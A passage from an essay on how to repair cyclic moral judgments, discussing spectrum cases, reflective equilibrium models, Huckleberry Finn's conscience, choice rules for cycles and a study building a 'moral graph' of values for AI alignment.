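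Most of these solutions are bizarre. If the judge reverses the verdict that life 13 is better than life 14, the remaining verdicts force the order 14, 15, and so on up to 26, then 1, 2, and so on up to 13. Life 14 is then the best and life 13 the worst, although their pains are almost equally intense. The only solution that keeps all neighbours together in the ranking reverses the verdict that life 26 is better than life 1.

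Someone who is convinced that life 26 is better than life 1 would probably not choose any of the other 25 solutions either. He would more naturally think that the lives get worse up to some point and then get better. If life 13 is the worst, this sensible view requires him to reverse all 13 verdicts that follow it, whereas each of the bizarre solutions reverses only one.

Suppose the judge compares all 325 pairs and departs from the trend only when comparing life 1 with life 26. Each of the 24 lives in between then forms a three-option cycle with those two. The verdict on lives 1 and 26 is the only one that is part of every cycle, so minimal-edit repair reverses it. But the number of three-option cycles depends only on how finely Rachels divided the scale.

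Principled repair needs a ranking of two principles:

- much longer pain is worse than slightly more intense pain
- no amount of mild pain is as bad as a year of agony

If the first ranks higher, the judge gives up the verdict on the ends, and life 26 becomes the worst. If the second ranks higher, he keeps that verdict. Each of the 25 verdicts on neighbouring lives is compatible with it, but together they complete the cycle, so the method of Medina and colleagues discards them all. He is left with the verdict that life 26 is better than life 1, and with none about the other 24 lives. The outcome depends on the question that philosophers already disagree about.

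Nebel isn't certain which verdict to give up. Some philosophers say that certain neighbours are on a par, meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Nebel thinks this fails in the spectrum that runs from bad to good, because something that isn't bad must be better than anything bad that it can be compared with. Somewhere along that spectrum, a life that isn't bad follows a bad one, so the two can't be on a par.

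He tentatively suggests that vagueness is the explanation. One dollar never seems to make the difference between being rich and not being rich, yet a billionaire is rich and someone with one dollar isn't. Similarly, a small drop in intensity never seems to outweigh a doubling of duration, but many small drops add up. On some theories of vagueness, one of the neighbouring verdicts is false and nobody can know which. On others, they can't all be true, yet no particular one is the false one. If theories of the second kind are right, a repair that picks one verdict to reverse is more precise than the facts are.

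### Random error and shared error

The economist Robin Hanson, whose Overcoming Bias post attributes cycles to noisy moral perception, thinks such cases should not change anyone's moral theory. He argues that the noise would produce about as many cycles as we see even if moral truth were perfectly transitive. Since intuitions are transitive most of the time, moral truth probably is too. Any particular cycle is therefore best explained by a mistake, even if moral truth does contain some cycles.

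Some invented numbers show how far repetition weakens this argument. Suppose that moral truth is cyclic for one triple of options in 100 and that a judge misperceives each pair 13 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. The chance that a cycle he reports is real then depends on how often he repeats it:

| Times he gives the same cycle, without exception | Chance that moral truth is cyclic |
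|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 75% |

If errors are independent, a few repetitions are enough to overturn Hanson's conclusion. He can reply that they aren't independent, because the same bias affects the judge every time. This is quite likely in spectrum cases, where many people make the same judgments. But the case for reversing as few verdicts as possible depends on independent errors. A biased judge may be wrong about 25 neighbouring lives for one reason. To repair his judgments, he has to find out what the bias is and which verdicts it affects.

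### Revising principles as well as verdicts

The judge could also think the conflict through. Philosophers' best-known account of how to do this is reflective equilibrium, which Nelson Goodman proposed in 1955 and John Rawls later named and applied to ethics. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a person who starts with some views, tries to systematise them with a few principles, and adjusts both until they fit together. In the wide version, which Norman Daniels defended, background theories also constrain the result.

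Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this into a model that a computer can run. A person has a set of commitments C and a theory T. The model scores each combination, given the initial commitments C₀:

Z = α_A × account(C, T) + α_S × systematicity(T) + α_F × faithfulness(C, C₀).

Account measures how well the theory and the commitments match. Systematicity is higher when fewer principles yield more consequences. Faithfulness falls with each initial commitment that the person drops or denies. The weights on these three measures add up to one. The program finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

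In one of their examples, a person starts with four commitments, numbered 2 to 5, and commitment 2 contradicts commitment 4. Giving up either would restore consistency, so counting gives a tie. But a single principle implies 3, 4 and 5, and nothing comparable supports 2. With weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.1, the model drops 2, adopts the principle and accepts its other consequences. It makes more changes than consistency requires, but it has a reason for them. (Another of their examples is symmetrical and still ends in a tie.)

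Within this model, minimal-edit repair puts all the weight on faithfulness and requires the commitments to be consistent. Principled repair takes a ranked set of principles as fixed and adjusts the verdicts once to fit them. Reflective equilibrium differs from both because a verdict can also count against a principle.

The kidney judge might ask why he puts local patients first. If his reason was that kidneys deteriorate on long journeys, and he learns that this one could reach D in good condition, he may drop the principle. His other four verdicts then give the ranking D, A, B, C. Or he may conclude that only courts should penalise drunk driving. He would then withdraw his verdict for D over A and reach the same ranking as minimal-edit repair: A, B, C, D. But he would have a reason for giving up that verdict, and he would give it up even if A and D were the only patients on the list.

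So neither repair reliably predicts what he would endorse. Minimal-edit repair predicts it well if his verdicts are already close to his considered view, and principled repair does if his ranking of principles would survive reflection. The trolley experiments give reason not to assume either condition holds, because participants who compared the two cases revised their views in opposite directions.

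Reflection may also leave a bad starting point largely intact. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel sums up this old objection as "garbage in – garbage out". He ran the model of Beisbart and colleagues with 11,250 set-ups and compared it with simpler procedures. One leaves the commitments unchanged if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random, which is similar to minimal-edit repair with an arbitrary choice among ties.

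With some weights, the model did significantly better than the simple procedures on measures including how far it moved from the starting point and whether inconsistencies remained. It generally did well when account and systematicity were weighted heavily. But these measures show only that the model is less conservative, which is not necessarily a moral improvement, because a person can move far from one prejudice and arrive at another.

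Different people may also reach different equilibria. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled communities in which every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard for members to converge on a small number of equilibria. If there is a truth about D and A, and two judges still contradict each other about them after careful reflection, at least one judge is wrong. Endorsement on reflection is therefore some evidence that a judgment is true, but it doesn't prove it.

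### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

A person's highest principle can be the mistaken part of his morality. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses an episode in Mark Twain's novel in which Huck's conscience begins to trouble him while he is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Everyone Huck knows treats slaves as property, and Miss Watson, who owns Jim, has never done Huck any harm. Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but his resolve weakens when Jim calls him his best friend. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says the man is white.

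Huck thinks he has done wrong by protecting Jim. Bennett stresses that all the reasons support conscience, and that Huck has only a feeling for Jim on the other side, which he regards as weakness. Bennett doesn't count sympathy as a moral judgment, so if Huck never judges that protecting Jim is better, his moral judgments may contain no cycle. They could be consistent and still terribly wrong, and neither repair would change them.

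Suppose, though, that sympathy does lead Huck to a verdict, as Bennett says it can. He might then make three judgments:

| Judgment | Principle |
|---|---|
| telling the hunters over keeping quiet | respect for property |
| keeping quiet over lying | honesty |
| lying over telling the hunters | loyalty to Jim |

If Huck ranks property first and loyalty last, as his upbringing taught him, principled repair removes the verdict that protects Jim, that lying is better than telling. The new order puts telling first, then keeping quiet, then lying, so Jim goes back to Miss Watson. Minimal-edit repair has three tied solutions, and two of them keep lying above telling. Choosing among them at random would protect that verdict two times in three, which is better than principled repair does, but only by luck.

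Bennett thinks it can be wrong to act on one's feelings. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor would do wrong to keep the doctor away out of sympathy. What he calls a bad morality can also override good feelings. He quotes Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, praising his men for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century theologian, apparently felt no conflict between his morality and his sympathies. He thought it right that the damned should suffer for ever, and Bennett finds little sign that he pitied them.

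Edwards's case suggests a drawback of repair that neither method accounts for. A verdict that conflicts with a person's principles may be the only sign that the principles are wrong. Once the person deletes it, their judgments are consistent and they have less reason to re-examine them. Anyone who repairs a set of moral judgments should at least keep a record of the original verdicts.

### Leaving the cycle alone

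The judge may prefer to change nothing until he knows more, but he still has to choose a patient. The usual rule is to take an option that no other beats. That doesn't help here, because each of the four patients loses to another. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. C beats only D, and B beats both C and D, so the rule excludes C and allows A, B and D. The judge can then draw lots among those three without withdrawing any verdict.

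The same separation is possible in spectrum cases. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that there are several ways to decide which option on a spectrum is best overall, and that they don't depend on whether betterness is transitive.

If betterness is transitive, the judge must withdraw at least three of his six verdicts to leave A and D unranked, whereas minimal-edit repair changes only one. Withdrawing D over A is not enough, because he still holds A over B and B over D, which together imply A over D. He must also withdraw a verdict from that chain and one from the chain through C. He could, for example, give up both verdicts about locality, which would leave D unranked against A, B and C.

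Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, chose to leave cycles unresolved. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about what they would pay attention to when answering difficult questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. Participants then said which of two values was wiser in a given situation. The paper defines one value as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, perhaps because the wiser value balances the other against further concerns. The answers become arrows between values in what the paper calls a moral graph.

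The researchers found only one small cycle and ignored its arrows when they combined the answers. They expect cycles mainly where one side's gain is the other's loss and no value balances the two. For such questions, they suggest separate models for different people, or a vote. Cycles may have been rare partly because participants judged stories, written by GPT-4, about people moving from one value to another. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants.

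A large graph loses little if the arrows in one small cycle are ignored, but the kidney case would lose all six verdicts, because each lies on at least one cycle. The balancing value is a better idea to borrow. The judge could look for a consideration that explains when the crash should matter and when locality should, instead of ranking one above the other. The finished graph seemed fair to 89 per cent of participants, which suggests that people can accept a result that doesn't favour their own value, but isn't evidence that the values at the top are the right ones.

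### Evidence against a particular verdict

The judge needs some reason, apart from the cycle, to think the verdict he gave up was mistaken before he can claim that the repair brought his judgments closer to the truth. A debunking explanation could supply one by showing, from how he came to the verdict, that he would have reached it whether or not it was true.

In spectrum cases, both sides have a debunking explanation. People's feelings don't grow in proportion to large numbers, so 33 million years of discomfort may not seem much worse than a thousand. If so, people are probably wrong to prefer life 26 to life 1. But people also sometimes ignore small differences, as the similarity rule suggests, and that would make their verdicts on neighbouring lives suspect.

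An experiment could help decide between these explanations. If the first pain lasts one minute instead of one year, 25 doublings bring the last one to about 64 years, which people can imagine. If most people still preferred the mild pain, large numbers would poorly explain their preference. The experimenter could also make the differences in intensity more vivid, to see whether people still preferred each pain to the next.

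A second kind of evidence against a verdict is that the judge withdraws it when he is calm, knows the facts and has heard the objections. This counts against the verdict only if he also considers what might support it. Huck, for example, had never heard anyone question slavery. If he had sat down to weigh his reasons, he would probably have turned Jim in, since all the reasons he knew favored doing so.

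The judge can also check whether a verdict depends on something he considers irrelevant. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of two situations, language models often changed their rankings. A person can test his own rankings the same way, or by changing only the patients' names.

For the kidney judge, evidence against his verdicts might look like this:

| Evidence | Against D over A | Against B over D and C over D |
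|---|---|---|
| Debunking | a drunk driver once injured his sister, and he is still angry | he feels loyal to the patients of his own hospital |
| Reflection | he decides that only courts should penalise drivers | he learns that the kidney would survive the journey |
| Irrelevant feature | he changes his mind when the driver has a different accent | he changes his mind when he imagines working in D's region |

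None of these findings would be conclusive. His anger, for example, might have made him notice something true about what drivers owe their victims. Several findings that support the same conclusion would be more persuasive, particularly if he looked just as hard for evidence against the verdicts he wants to keep.

Such evidence often affects a whole principle. If the judge favours local patients only out of loyalty to his hospital, the verdicts B over D and C over D both lose their support. Minimal-edit repair would count two changes, although he has corrected one mistake. Grouping verdicts by principle, as principled repair does, makes sense here, but he chooses which group to give up using the evidence rather than the principle's rank.

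A verdict that loses its support may still be true, however. Without the two verdicts about locality, the judge has no direct reason to rank B and D either way. He still puts D ahead of A because of the crash and A ahead of B because of waiting time. If betterness is transitive, D comes ahead of B and gets the kidney. If Temkin is right, that doesn't follow, and the judge has to compare B and D again.
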